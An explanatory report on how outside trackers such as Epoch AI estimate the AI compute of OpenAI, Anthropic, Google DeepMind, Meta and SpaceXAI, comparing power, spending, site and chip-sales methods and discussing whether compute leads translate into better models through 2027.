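# Compute advantage in the race between AI developers: estimating leads and judging whether they last through 2027

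## What a compute lead is and why it is thought to decide the race

Companies that develop large AI models depend on computing power, or *compute*, which is the capacity of the AI chips they can use to do research, train models and run them for customers. A *compute lead* is the ratio of one developer's compute to another's on the same date. If one company has the equivalent of 1.5 million top-grade chips and its rival has 1 million, the lead is 1.5. Developers, investors and forecasters often use this ratio to predict who will win the race, reasoning that the developer with the most chips will pull ahead. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has highlighted its compute advantage over its rival Anthropic to investors, as taekim reported in *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors*. The question is whether a developer with more compute today will have the better models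 a year from now.

### What the chips do

An AI chip is a processor that performs very large numbers of multiplications and additions at once. Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) are the best known, but Google designs its own chip, the TPU, and Amazon designs one called Trainium. Researchers use the chips to train full-size models and to run experiments, often by training small models to test whether a new method or a different mix of data is an improvement. Running a finished model, such as when someone asks a chatbot a question or sets a coding agent to work, is called *inference* and uses the same kinds of chip.

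Training is where the link between compute and quality is most direct. A language model is a very large set of adjustable numbers, its parameters. During training it predicts the next fragment of a text (a *token*), and the software then nudges the parameters so that the next guess comes out slightly better. A common rule of thumb puts the cost at six arithmetic operations per parameter per token:

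training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

More compute therefore pays for a larger model, more text, or both. Researchers have found that prediction error falls as training compute rises, along a curve regular enough to plan by:

error ≈ floor + a × C^(−b)

C is the training compute, a and b are constants that researchers fit to past runs, and the floor is the error that no amount of compute removes. Because b is small, compute has to grow by a large multiple to reduce the error noticeably. If b is 0.05, for example, ten times the compute removes about 11% of the error above the floor, and 1.5 times the compute removes about 2%. Models with lower prediction error have tended to give better answers and write better code, though the improvement has been much less smooth than the curve might suggest.

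The research institute Epoch AI calls the growth of training runs and of research compute "a crucial ingredient" in better models (*Our estimates of how much computing power is used*, 2026) and credits compute with much of the progress so far (*Will financing bottleneck AI compute?*, 2026). One exception is Llama 4 Behemoth, which Meta trained on 32,000 Nvidia H100 chips in the largest run it disclosed in 2025 but never released (Epoch AI, *AI Chip Users Documentation*, 2026).

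Compute also helps in slower ways. Researchers with more chips can try more ideas before they commit to a big run, and a company with more chips can serve more customers, whose payments buy further chips. This loop is a large part of why people expect a lead to reinforce itself. A company short of chips can still get them if it has the money, but it may have to pay much more for them. Anthropic usually books capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, but in 2026 demand exceeded what it had booked, and it bought $5 billion of short-term capacity at well above its long-term prices, as Hindustan Times reported in *Anthropic reports $567 million loss*.

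### Three units and what they leave out

The most careful comparisons use the *H100-equivalent* (H100e), which measures an AI chip's computing power in Nvidia H100s, a chip launched in 2022. Epoch AI takes the peak number of 8-bit operations a chip can perform per second, divides it by the H100's figure of 1,979 trillion, and multiplies by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 can perform about 2.3 times as many of these operations per second as an H100, so a million of them count as 2.3 million H100e. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that a developer with 1 million H100e could run dozens of training runs the size of GPT-4's at the same time.

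H100e measures peak arithmetic. Real workloads run below the peak, and some rented chips stand idle. The unit also ignores memory and the speed at which chips pass data to each other, both of which matter a good deal when a model is serving users. Epoch AI introduced a second measure in November 2026, listed in *Our latest work*, that covers memory and communication between chips. By that measure, the capacity to run AI agents (models that work through long tasks with tools) grew 4.6-fold in a year, while plain 8-bit compute grew 2.6-fold. Two fleets with the same H100e could therefore differ widely in how many customers they can serve.

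*Gigawatts* (GW) measure the electrical power of the data centres a developer uses. OpenAI is the only leading developer to have published its total compute over several years, and it did so in gigawatts. Gigawatt figures can be hard to compare because they may cover only the chips, all the computing equipment, or the whole site including cooling. Epoch AI estimates that a data centre draws roughly twice the rated power of the chips inside it. Newer chips also do more work per watt. On Epoch AI's figures for power per installed chip, a gigawatt of H100s comes to about 690,000 H100e, and a gigawatt of Nvidia's later GB200s to about 1.2 million. A company using H100s can therefore match the gigawatts of a rival using GB200s but have little more than half the compute.

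*Compute spending in dollars* is the figure reported most often, because it appears in company filings and leaked accounts. Josh You of Epoch AI, in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, growing about fourfold a year against threefold for OpenAI. Spending is an imperfect measure of compute, because a dollar buys different amounts at different times and for different buyers. Hourly GPU rental prices rose by about 30% in the first months of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), and SpaceX's managers say that old H100s now rent for more than they did when new, as Hindustan Times reported in *SpaceX AI growth puts Nvidia and CoreWeave stocks in focus*. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimates that a TPUv7 costs 44% less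 per hour to own and run than a GB200 of similar speed, which favours Google and perhaps those who rent from it.

The size of a lead can depend heavily on the unit used to measure it. Anthropic's reported cloud bill for 2025 was $6.8 billion and OpenAI's was $16.3 billion, or 2.4 times as much. Measured in power capacity at the end of that year, OpenAI's lead was only about 1.4 times, if its own estimate of Anthropic's capacity is right. Epoch AI offers several explanations for the difference without settling on one: Anthropic may have added most of its capacity late in the year, it may pay less per chip, its chips may do less computation per watt, or the two figures may use different accounting.

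Figures in all three units can also include chips that are not yet running. In August 2026 OpenAI leased a 10 GW campus, more than five times the 1.9 GW it had at the end of 2025 (Deutscher, *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy*, 2026). Anthropic has commitments of about $895 billion, nearly all for compute, equipment leases and data centres, and only some $70 billion of that falls due within twelve months. Even the yearly budgets of the big cloud companies go partly to leases and power contracts for later capacity (Axios, *AI's compute wars*, 2026). Announcements are mostly about *contracted capacity*, which developers have signed deals for in later years, but next spring's models will come from *operational capacity*, which is running now.

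### The five developers with the most compute

Epoch AI believes five US developers had the most compute in 2025 and 2026. Its central estimates for the end of 2025 range from about 0.6 million H100e for the smallest of the five to 1.7 million for the largest. Together, the five probably had less than half of the world's working AI compute.

OpenAI and Anthropic own very little hardware. OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and the specialist cloud company CoreWeave, and it keeps adding suppliers. In *TensorWave OpenAI deal*, Dina (2026) reported that OpenAI added TensorWave in November 2026, in a six-year deal for 457 megawatts of AMD chips. Anthropic trains and runs its Claude models on Trainium, TPUs and Nvidia GPUs. It names Amazon as its primary cloud provider, and Google is its other long-standing supplier. Anthropic has begun to go beyond ordinary cloud rental, with about $161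 billion of equipment leases linked to the chip company Broadcom.

Google DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs are divisions of much larger companies and share their parent companies' compute with other businesses. Google owns about a quarter of the world's AI compute, more than any other firm, but DeepMind gets only part of it. Around half of Google's machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business, which serves outside customers, including Anthropic, and business users of Google's own Gemini models. Some of the rest supports other Google products. Meta owns roughly a tenth of the world total and uses much of it to choose posts and advertisements for its social networks. It has also signed deals to rent capacity from Google, Oracle and others.

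SpaceXAI, called xAI before SpaceX acquired it, mostly uses SpaceX's data centres at the two Colossus sites near Memphis, Tennessee. Since May 2026, SpaceX has rented all of Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2 to Anthropic. Google also pays SpaceX about $920 million a month for capacity. Anthropic can end its agreements on 90 days' notice once fixed periods run out in January and March 2027, as Business Today reported in *SpaceX’s AI business gets a major boost from Anthropic*. Enough compute to change the ranking of the five developers could therefore change hands within a few months, without any new data centres.

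Chinese developers, and others that publish their models for anyone to download and run, compete with much less compute. Their progress is therefore a natural test of how closely a company can follow the leaders with fewer chips.

### Four leads that people confuse

A claim that some company "leads in AI" may refer to its compute, to the best model it has released, to the best model it has built and kept in-house, or to its revenue. These can disagree. Take two invented companies, Alder and Birch, and suppose that a single test scores all their models:

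| | Alder | Birch | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | 2 million H100e | 1 million H100e | Alder |
| Best released model | 150 points | 154 points | Birch |
| Best unreleased model | 160 points | 157 points | Alder |
| Revenue last quarter | $8 billion | $12 billion | Birch |

In a plausible case, Alder gives most of its chips to a free chatbot with hundreds of millions of users, who each bring in little money, while Birch sells coding agents to businesses. Alder has finished a stronger model but is still testing it for safety. A reviewer who compares the products on sale will name Birch as the leader, but an engineer at Alder who already works with the new model will disagree. When Alder releases it, the public ranking will reverse in a day, although neither company's compute has changed.

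To test the claim that compute decides the race, one has to compare developers' compute at one date with their models at a later one. Birch's better product today does not refute the claim, since Alder may not have had time to use its larger fleet to build a better model. Alder's release would confirm the claim only if Alder had the larger fleet while it was building the model.

Revenue is currently the clearest example of a lead that does not match the lead in compute. OpenAI had more compute than Anthropic at the end of 2025, yet Anthropic took in about $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026. OpenAI took in about $10 billion that quarter, according to Wall Street Journal figures cited in *Выручка OpenAI в третьем квартале составила $10 млрд* on the Russian trade site Sostav. The two companies count revenue differently. When a cloud company sells access to Claude, Anthropic counts the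 whole sale as revenue, while OpenAI has historically counted only a share of comparable sales. OpenAI estimated that its own method would have cut Anthropic's revenue by around a quarter in early 2026. The same cut to the third-quarter figure would still leave nearly $13 billion, so the accounting difference alone probably does not explain the gap.

A lead in unreleased models is the hardest kind for outsiders to see. It may also matter most for future progress, because a developer can use an unreleased model in its own research.

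### Who does the counting

Developers publish little about their compute, and most of the available figures come from a few outside trackers. Epoch AI estimates who buys, owns and uses AI chips, and gives ranges of uncertainty. It also publishes data on revenue, funding and staff in *Leading AI companies*, and a combined score for model quality, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, published by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, projects the world's AI compute and how it is divided among the leading developers to December 2027. Industry analysts such as SemiAnalysis sell detailed models of chip fleets and rental prices and share some of the results publicly. The press, above all The Information, prints leaked financial figures that other outlets repeat, as in CNA's *OpenAI expects cash burn to surge to $45 billion in 2026* (2026).

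These trackers use one another's data. Epoch AI's estimate of Anthropic's compute at the end of 2024 starts from The Information's report of Anthropic's cloud spending, and its estimate for DeepMind draws partly on SemiAnalysis. When two trackers give the same number, it is worth checking whether both got it from the same leak.

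## Estimating a developer's compute from outside

None of the five leading developers publishes a full count of the chips it uses. Outsiders have to estimate a developer's compute, in H100e, from any of four kinds of evidence: the electricity its data centres draw, what it pays for compute, the sites where it runs its chips, and the chips that manufacturers have sold. Epoch AI uses all four for its AI Chip Users data and picks the method with the best evidence for each developer. It counts all the compute a developer can use, whether owned or rented, including idle rented chips.

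### Converting power into chips

OpenAI's published capacity was 0.2 GW at the end of 2023, 0.6 GW a year later and about 1.9 GW by the end of 2025. To estimate the number of chips from the last figure, Epoch AI has to judge what OpenAI's gigawatts measure. It puts a 90% chance on IT power, the peak draw of the computing equipment without cooling, and 10% on the power of the whole facility, in which case the IT power would be lower by a factor of 1.1 to 1.7. Epoch AI also allows for rounding, and thinks the true figure is slightly more likely to be above the published one than below it. Its median after these adjustments is 1,950 megawatts (MW).

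The next step is to guess which chips use that power. OpenAI mostly rents Nvidia chips on contracts of several years, so Epoch AI assumes that each year's new capacity has the same mix as Nvidia's sales, with a delay of about three months between sale and use. At the end of 2025, this gives about 1.5 Hopper chips (the H100 and H200) for every newer Blackwell chip (the GB200 and GB300). A Hopper chip draws about 1,450 watts, including its share of the server and other equipment, and counts as 1 H100e. A Blackwell chip draws about 2,090 watts and counts as 2.53 H100e. The average H100e in this mix therefore needs about 1,060 watts, and 1,950 MW would run 1.84 million H100e. OpenAI's fleet probably still included A100s, the generation before Hopper, which provide less compute per watt. That helps explain why Epoch AI's median is lower, at 1.74 million.

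Epoch AI gives a median for each of the three years, and dividing the disclosed power by it shows how fast the fleet became more efficient:

| End of year | Disclosed power | Median estimate | Watts per H100e | Watts per H100e added that year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0.2 GW | 103,000 H100e | 1,940 | – |
| 2024 | 0.6 GW | 386,000 H100e | 1,550 | 1,410 |
| 2025 | 1.9 GW | 1,743,000 H100e | 1,090 | 960 |

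The fall comes from newer chips. An A100 performs just under a third as many operations as an H100. One H100e takes about 2,900 watts with A100s, 1,450 with H100s and 830 with GB200s. At 1,940 watts per H100e, the 2023 fleet looks like a mix of A100s and H100s, with about half the power going to each. Nearly all the capacity added in 2024 was Hopper, and about two thirds of the power added in 2025 went to Blackwell chips. As a result, OpenAI's power grew about 9.5-fold in two years while its compute grew 17-fold.

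These watts per H100e are inferred from the assumption that OpenAI's chips resemble Nvidia's sales. If OpenAI got Blackwell chips earlier than other buyers, it had more compute than the table shows. Rounding also matters more in the early years, since an error of 50 MW is a quarter of the 2023 figure but less than 3% of the 2025 figure. The largest risk is misreading what OpenAI meant by a gigawatt. Epoch AI calculates that if OpenAI meant facility power, it had only a little over 1 million H100e at the end of 2025, which Epoch AI considers surprisingly low.

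OpenAI's figures probably also leave out the chips that Microsoft uses to run OpenAI's models for Microsoft's own customers. Epoch AI thinks these could amount to as much as a quarter of OpenAI's own fleet. OpenAI cannot move these chips to research, so leaving them out seems right when comparing who can build the better model, though it would be wrong when comparing how many people use each company's models.

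### Dividing spending by the price of a chip-hour

Where a developer's power is unknown but its bills have leaked, the calculation is short:

H100e = yearly rate of spending ÷ (price per H100e-hour × 8,760 hours)

Epoch AI uses this method to estimate Anthropic's compute at the end of 2024. The Information had reported that Anthropic spent $2.5 billion on cloud compute in 2024 and $6.8 billion in 2025. Spending was growing so fast that the annual rate in December 2024 was far above that year's total, so Epoch AI fits a growth curve to both totals and puts that rate at about $3.6 billion. It assumes a price of $1.95 per H100e-hour, somewhat below the going rate for a one-year rental, because Anthropic signs longer contracts and uses cheaper chips. The resulting estimate is 209,000 H100e, with a 90% interval from 145,000 to 298,000.

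Epoch AI can compare the spending method with the power method only for OpenAI. For the end of 2025, spending gives 1.64 million H100e and power gives 1.74 million. The estimates for the end of 2024 agree less well, at 506,000 from spending and 384,000 from power. Epoch AI prefers the power figures because the spending method requires guessing both the December rate and the price.

The price has become the harder of the two to guess. Google, for example, gets 110,000 of SpaceX's chips from October 2026 for $920 million a month. If they are Blackwell chips, as Epoch AI presumes, they come to about 280,000 H100e, and Google pays about $4.50 per H100e-hour. Dividing the payment by the $1.95 per H100e-hour used for Anthropic would give about 650,000 H100e, more than twice the Blackwell-based estimate. This error was probably small in 2024 and 2025, when most compute came from long contracts at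 fairly similar prices. It is likely to be larger for a company that buys capacity in a hurry.

Developers' compute bills may also cover different things. Anthropic pays for the compute used to run Claude when cloud companies sell it, while OpenAI did not pay for the compute used to run its models when Microsoft sold them. Epoch AI estimates that Claude sales through cloud companies used roughly 10% of Anthropic's compute in 2025.

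### Adding up known data centres

SpaceXAI's compute is the easiest to count, because nearly all of it was at two sites at the end of 2025 and SpaceX has described both in its filings. Colossus 1 had 200,000 Hopper and 30,000 Blackwell chips, or about 276,000 H100e. The first phase of Colossus 2 had 110,000 GB200s, or about 278,000 H100e. Epoch AI adds about 61,000 H100e for smaller sites and rented cloud capacity, based loosely on SpaceX's reported costs. The total is 615,000 H100e, matching Epoch AI's launch table. Epoch AI's documentation gives 635,000 because it includes a one-in-three chance that part of Colossus 2's second phase was already running, though Epoch AI's reading of satellite images suggests that it was not.

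Counting sites works much less well for a developer that rents from many suppliers. Anthropic's largest known site is Project Rainier in Indiana, which Amazon built for it. Epoch AI counts about 700,000 of Amazon's Trainium2 chips there, or 470,000 H100e. A second Amazon site in Mississippi, with about 200,000 H100e, is probably Anthropic's too. The two sites suggest that Anthropic has at least 500,000 to 700,000 H100e, but it also rented many Nvidia chips and TPUs elsewhere, so they account for only about half of Epoch AI's median estimate of the company's compute. The method works even less well for OpenAI, because the only working campus in its Stargate building programme is smaller than the Indiana site.

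A count of chips at a site also doesn't show who uses them. Until May 2026, Epoch AI could assume that SpaceXAI used all of Colossus. Since then, Epoch AI has had to subtract the compute that SpaceX rents to Anthropic, Google and the start-up Reflection AI, and the size of Anthropic's share of Colossus 2 is not public.

### Following chips from sale to owner to user

Google DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs disclose neither their power nor their compute spending, so Epoch AI has to estimate their compute starting from the world's total chip sales. Its Chip Sales data is based mainly on chip makers' reported revenue. Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* uses this data to show that the world's stock of AI compute has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. Sales growth has slowed since the surge of 2023, and the compute sold each quarter has grown about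 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, by You.

A second dataset, Chip Owners, uses company statements, analysts' estimates and press reports of large purchases to divide these chips among buyers. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that five US companies (Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle) own over 70% of the world's AI compute, and that Chinese companies own just over 5%. The Chinese share excludes smuggled chips and any capacity that Chinese companies rent abroad, so it may understate what Chinese developers can use.

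For DeepMind, Epoch AI then takes these steps:

1. Google owned about 1.23 million H100e of Nvidia chips and 3.73 million of TPUs at the end of 2025, or nearly 5 million in all.
2. About 69% of these were running, which leaves 3.42 million. The rest were in transit, in storage or waiting for installation.
3. Half of Google's machine-learning compute went to its cloud business, according to its finance chief. Epoch AI guesses that 35% of that half ran DeepMind's models for business customers.
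4. It guesses that DeepMind used 57% of the other half, for research and for consumer products such as the Gemini chatbot.
5. DeepMind's share of the whole is therefore 0.5 × 35% + 0.5 × 57% = 46%, or 1.58 million H100e.

The calculation for Meta is similar. Meta owned 2.31 million H100e, of which about 1.72 million were running. Epoch AI assigns just over half of the running capacity to Meta's AI lab and adds about 91,000 H100e of rented capacity, for a total of 996,000.

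The weak point in the middle of this chain is the delay between a chip's sale and its first use. Chip makers book revenue on delivery, and the first buyer is often a company that assembles servers. The cloud company CoreWeave had cut its installation time from about three months to weeks by late 2025, but early that year many GB200s sat unused for months because their racks overheated. Epoch AI estimates that of the 20 million H100e sold industry-wide by the end of 2025, 16 million were operating if the delay was three months, but only 12 million if it was six.

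Using one typical delay for every chip also introduces an error. Suppose a company's stock of chips triples in a year, from 1 million to 3 million, and a third of its chips start work at once while the others wait a year. Of the 3 million chips, 1 million started at once. Two thirds of the original 1 million have also finished waiting, which brings the total at work to about 1.67 million. An analyst who applied the typical one-year delay to every chip would count only 1 million.

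### The estimates for December 2025

These are the medians and 90% intervals that Epoch AI published in September 2026. The last two columns follow from them by division.

| Developer | Main method | Median (H100e) | 90% interval (H100e) | Top of interval ÷ bottom | Median as share of OpenAI's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Power | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | 1.7 | 100% |
| Google DeepMind | Chip sales | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | 2.5 | 91% |
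| Anthropic | Power | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | 2.0 | 68% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | Chip sales | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | 2.7 | 57% |
| SpaceXAI | Data centres | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | 1.3 | 35% |

Epoch AI calculates the intervals with a Monte Carlo simulation. It gives every uncertain input a range of values and says how likely each value is. A computer picks a value for each input at random, does the whole calculation, and repeats the process many times. The median is the middle result, and the interval runs from the 5th percentile to the 95th. The intervals are only as reliable as the input ranges, and Epoch AI (2026) admits that some of those are guesswork.

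DeepMind and Meta have the widest intervals because nobody outside knows how their parent companies divide the chips. One can see how much this matters by comparing the top and bottom of each input's range. For DeepMind the top is about 1.4 times the bottom for the chips Google owns, 1.6 times for the share in operation and 2.1 times for DeepMind's share. When independent inputs of this kind multiply, the squares of their logarithms add up:

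(ln 1.4)² + (ln 1.6)² + (ln 2.1)² ≈ (ln 2.5)²

This gives almost exactly the spread in the table. If Google published DeepMind's share, the two remaining inputs would give a spread of about 1.8, close to OpenAI's. A similar disclosure by Meta would narrow its interval to about the same width.

The evidence on these shares is thin and partly contradictory. SemiAnalysis estimates that DeepMind's training and research alone take about 40% of Google's compute. Epoch AI notes that this is hard to reconcile with the finance chief's statement that half goes to the cloud business, because DeepMind's consumer products would then use most of the remainder, leaving little for search, advertising and everything else. In Google's accounts, "Alphabet-level activities", which are mostly shared AI research, cost $16.8 billion in 2025, not far below OpenAI's $19 billion of research and development costs.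 DeepMind may therefore have had about as much research compute as OpenAI, although nobody outside Google knows how much of the money was spent on chips.

Commentators on a podcast in mid-2025 estimated that Meta uses 50 to 60% of its GPUs to choose which posts and advertisements to show, while SemiAnalysis estimates that Meta's AI lab gets about half of the compute the company added that year. Epoch AI puts the lab's share at 33% to 80% and calls its own method "vibe-sy". It has firmer evidence on what Meta rents. In early 2026, CoreWeave's accounts showed two customers that each provided more than 10% of its revenue, almost certainly Microsoft and OpenAI. Meta was therefore paying CoreWeave at most 10% of that revenue, or about $800 million a year, regardless of the size of the deal it had announced.

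The table's intervals imply about a 40% chance that DeepMind had more compute than OpenAI, so the order of those two is uncertain. This assumes that the errors in their estimates are independent, which seems reasonable because one estimate is based on power and the other on chip sales. A similar calculation gives a roughly 8% chance that Anthropic had more compute than OpenAI, and a 5% chance that Meta did.

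The chance that Anthropic had more compute than OpenAI is probably even lower than one in twelve. Epoch AI warns in its notes on Chip Owners that two intervals can overlap because both contain the same error. If analysts misjudge the world's total of Nvidia chips, for example, every owner's count is wrong in the same direction and the order of the owners does not change. The estimates for OpenAI and Anthropic share some errors of this kind, since the power figures for both come from OpenAI. OpenAI had also raised about 50% more money than Anthropic by the end of 2025, and Epoch AI considers it almost certain that OpenAI had significantly more compute.

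### Why Anthropic's power and its bill disagree

The size of OpenAI's compute lead is harder to estimate. Anthropic had 1.4 GW at the end of 2025, which was 74% of OpenAI's 1.9 GW, and Epoch AI's median estimates put Anthropic's compute at 68% of OpenAI's. But Anthropic's reported cloud bill for that year was only 42% of OpenAI's. Epoch AI listed possible reasons for this discrepancy, and figures that have come out since then allow a rough test of them.

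Late growth explains part of the gap, because the bills cover all of 2025 while the gigawatt figures are for its last day. If both companies' spending had grown steadily through 2025, OpenAI's annual rate would have reached about $24 billion by the end of the year and Anthropic's about $11 billion, which raises Anthropic's spending only from 42% to 44% of OpenAI's. But Anthropic's spending did not grow steadily. According to its later share prospectus, it spent $2.33 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2025 and about $5 billion in the second.

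Anthropic's compute spending was still rising at the start of 2026, so its rate in December was probably lower than its first-quarter rate. *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (Hindustan Times) reports revenue of $11.6 billion in the second quarter, and *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reports $2.08 of revenue for each dollar of compute. Compute therefore cost about $5.6 billion in the second quarter, which leaves $3.4 billion for the first, or $13.5 billion at a yearly rate. Even at that rate, Anthropic would have been spending 55% as much as OpenAI, so growth late in the year would close less than half of the gap between 42% and 74%.

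**Cheaper chips** could account for much of the rest. To get 68% of OpenAI's compute for 55% of its spending, Anthropic would have had to pay about $1.30 per H100e-hour against OpenAI's $1.60, or a fifth less. That is believable, because Anthropic relies heavily on Amazon's and Google's own chips, on which it pays no margin to Nvidia. SemiAnalysis also estimates a lower hourly cost for the TPUv7, but that is the cost to the chip's owner, and Google may keep much of the saving. The estimate also doesn't cover Trainium2 chips, which probably made up over half of Anthropic's fleet, and Amazon does not publish what it charges Anthropic for them.

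Less efficient chips make little difference. A megawatt of Trainium2 chips gives about 754 H100e, compared with 977 for the rest of Anthropic's fleet, but raising the Trainium2 share from 20% to 80% lowers Epoch AI's estimate for Anthropic by only 15%. Accounting differences make the puzzle slightly worse, because Anthropic's bill includes the chips behind its partners' sales of Claude, while OpenAI's excludes the equivalent.

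The 1.4 GW figure may also be wrong. Mint's *Why was Claude Mythos really delayed?* reports that it comes from a memo in which OpenAI told investors that its lead was large and growing. OpenAI had a reason to choose a low number for its rival, but a higher one would widen the gap with the bill. A more likely error is that the memo defined power differently for the two companies. If OpenAI estimated the power of Anthropic's whole facilities but gave only IT power for itself, Anthropic's comparable figure could be as low as 1.0 or 1.2 GW, which is 53 to 63% of OpenAI's. It is very unlikely to be lower, because the two Amazon sites alone would draw close to 0.9 GW.

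Anthropic probably had between 55 and 70% of OpenAI's compute at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's estimate of 68% is near the top of that range. OpenAI therefore probably had between 1.4 and 1.8 times as much compute as Anthropic. Comparing the two companies' cloud bills gives a ratio of 2.4, which is too high.

### Checking the estimates against company accounts

Anthropic filed its S-1, the prospectus for its share sale, on 26 October 2026. Outsiders could then compare the trackers' figures for its spending with the company's own for the first time.

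| Period | Trackers and press | Anthropic's prospectus |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $6.8 billion | $7.33 billion |
| First quarter of 2026 | about $3 billion | about $3.4 billion (derived) |
| Second quarter of 2026 | about $6 billion | about $5.6 billion (derived) |
| First half of 2026 | about $9 billion | $8.95 billion |

NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Boasts $16B In H1 Sales Despite $80.7B Net Loss* gives the half-year total from the public filing as $8.945 billion. The 2025 total is less certain because Reuters' *Anthropic's IPO filings* took it from a copy of the prospectus that its reporters saw in September, before the public filing, and the final document could differ. Reuters also reported that 2025 spending was triple the previous year's, which implies about $2.4 billion for 2024, close to the $2.5 billion Epoch AI had used.

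The estimate for 2025 was thus about 7% too low, well within Epoch AI's 20% margin. That is closer than one might expect given the method. Epoch AI took the $4.1 billion training cost from a report by The Information and calculated the cost of serving customers from the same report's figures for revenue ($4.5 billion) and gross margin (40%). The remaining 60% of revenue, $2.7 billion, was the cost of serving customers. The revenue and margin figures were Anthropic's own optimistic projections from December. Part of the 7% gap may also come from differing definitions, since "compute and infrastructure" could cover more than cloud bills.

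The agreement mostly shows that The Information's sources were good. Leaks can still mislead when they cover only one supplier. Anthropic spent $2.66 billion with Amazon in the first nine months of 2025, according to the writer Ed Zitron, quoted in OSnews' *This is how much Anthropic and Cursor spend on Amazon Web Services*. Judging by the prospectus, it spent about $4.4 billion on compute in that time, so the Amazon bill was only about 60% of the total.

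The check on OpenAI is much rougher. Its audited accounts for 2025 leaked, again through Zitron, and capefearadvisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* reports that OpenAI had costs of $34 billion and paid close to half of that to Microsoft. That would be around $16 or $17 billion, close to the $16.3 billion that Epoch AI uses for all of OpenAI's cloud compute. The match is partly luck, because OpenAI also rented from Oracle and CoreWeave and may have paid Microsoft for things other than compute. Nvidia also gave a hint when it told investors that an "AI research and deployment company", which is how OpenAI describes itself, contributed a "meaningful amount" of its revenue through cloud providers. On Epoch AI's figures, OpenAI's fleet was about 13% of all the Nvidia compute sold by the end of 2025.

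These accounts only confirm spending, so an outsider still has to guess the price per H100e-hour to convert Anthropic's $7.33 billion into a fleet size. A 20% error in the price produces an error of about 20% in the fleet size. No equivalent check exists for DeepMind, because Google does not report the lab's compute costs separately.

### Estimates for late 2026

Epoch AI has no formal estimate for the end of 2026, and the available figures are less reliable than those for 2025. In May, Epoch AI cited outside forecasts that OpenAI and Anthropic would each have 5 to 6 GW by December. In October, *AI*, a newsletter that discusses The Information's reporting, gave 5 GW for Anthropic (Parekh, 2026). The two Anthropic figures may well come from the same source.

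Spending provides a partly separate test. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company expects to spend $50 billion on compute in 2026. If spending grows steadily through the year, it will reach an annual rate of about $83 billion in December. That would pay for 4.7 million H100e at $2 an hour each, or 5.9 million at the $1.60 OpenAI seems to have paid a year earlier. The power forecast of 5 to 6 GW gives a similar result, between 5.5 and 6.7 million H100e if all the added capacity uses GB200s.

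If Anthropic's spending keeps growing fourfold a year from the nearly $10 billion that You reports for the third quarter, its annualized spending will reach about $67 billion in December. At $2 per H100e-hour, that would pay for 3.8 million H100e. At Anthropic's apparent 2025 price of $1.30, it would pay for 5.9 million, but Anthropic has probably paid far more for some of the capacity it added in 2026. Its 5 GW would come to about 4.3 million H100e at last year's efficiency, and more with newer chips. A fleet of around 4 to 5 million H100e in December therefore looks plausible, which would put Anthropic closer to OpenAI than a year earlier.

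SpaceXAI may have gained little compute between mid-2026 and December. SpaceX had about 1.4 million H100e in mid-2026, and Epoch AI estimates that about 1.1 million were left for its own lab after Anthropic took over Colossus 1. Google's contract removes about another 280,000 from October. Epoch AI expects Colossus 2 to reach about 1.8 million H100e by early 2027, so the lab could have about 0.8 to 1.5 million in December, depending on how quickly the new chips come online and how much of the site Anthropic uses.

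## Finding how much compute goes into the next model

A developer's total compute sets an upper limit on what it can put into its next model. Some of that compute has to go to serving current users, and the share differs a good deal between companies. OpenAI serves around a billion people, many of whom pay nothing, while Anthropic earns much of its money from businesses that pay for what they use. The share can also grow when a product becomes popular, leaving fewer chips for research, and shrink when a developer finds a way to run its models with less compute.

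Whatever serving leaves over is research compute, which covers experiments, training and the company's internal use of its own models. When two companies divide their fleets differently, the lead in research compute is

research lead = total lead × (leader's research share ÷ follower's research share)

### How developers divide their compute

Reported figures suggest that OpenAI split its 2025 compute about evenly between research and serving users, and that research took a larger share in 2024, according to Epoch AI. Roughly $8 billion of its $16.3 billion compute bill for 2025 went to research. Leaked figures for Anthropic show $4.1 billion for training and $2.7 billion for serving customers in the same year, which puts research at 60%.

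A newer estimate by Downing, a journalist at Tom's Hardware, covers Anthropic's $8.9 billion compute bill for the first half of 2026. Downing estimates that at most 27% went to serving customers and at least 66% to training, research and internal use, which leaves about 7% unassigned. Anthropic disclosed the total, but the method behind Downing's split is not public.

| Developer | Period | Research | Serving | Basis |
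|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2025 | about 50% | about 50% | Press reports |
| Anthropic | 2025 | 60% | 40% | Press reports |
| Anthropic | First half of 2026 | at least 66% | at most 27% | Journalist's estimate |
| MiniMax | January–September 2025 | 79% | 21% | Listing documents |
| Z.ai | First half of 2025 | 95% | 5% | Listing documents |

The last two are Chinese developers that listed their shares in January 2026, and Epoch AI took their figures from the documents they had to publish. They had few customers to serve, so nearly all their compute could go to research, which narrows the gap with the leaders somewhat. At a yearly rate, Anthropic spent about 18 times as much as Z.ai on all compute, but only 11 times as much on research compute.

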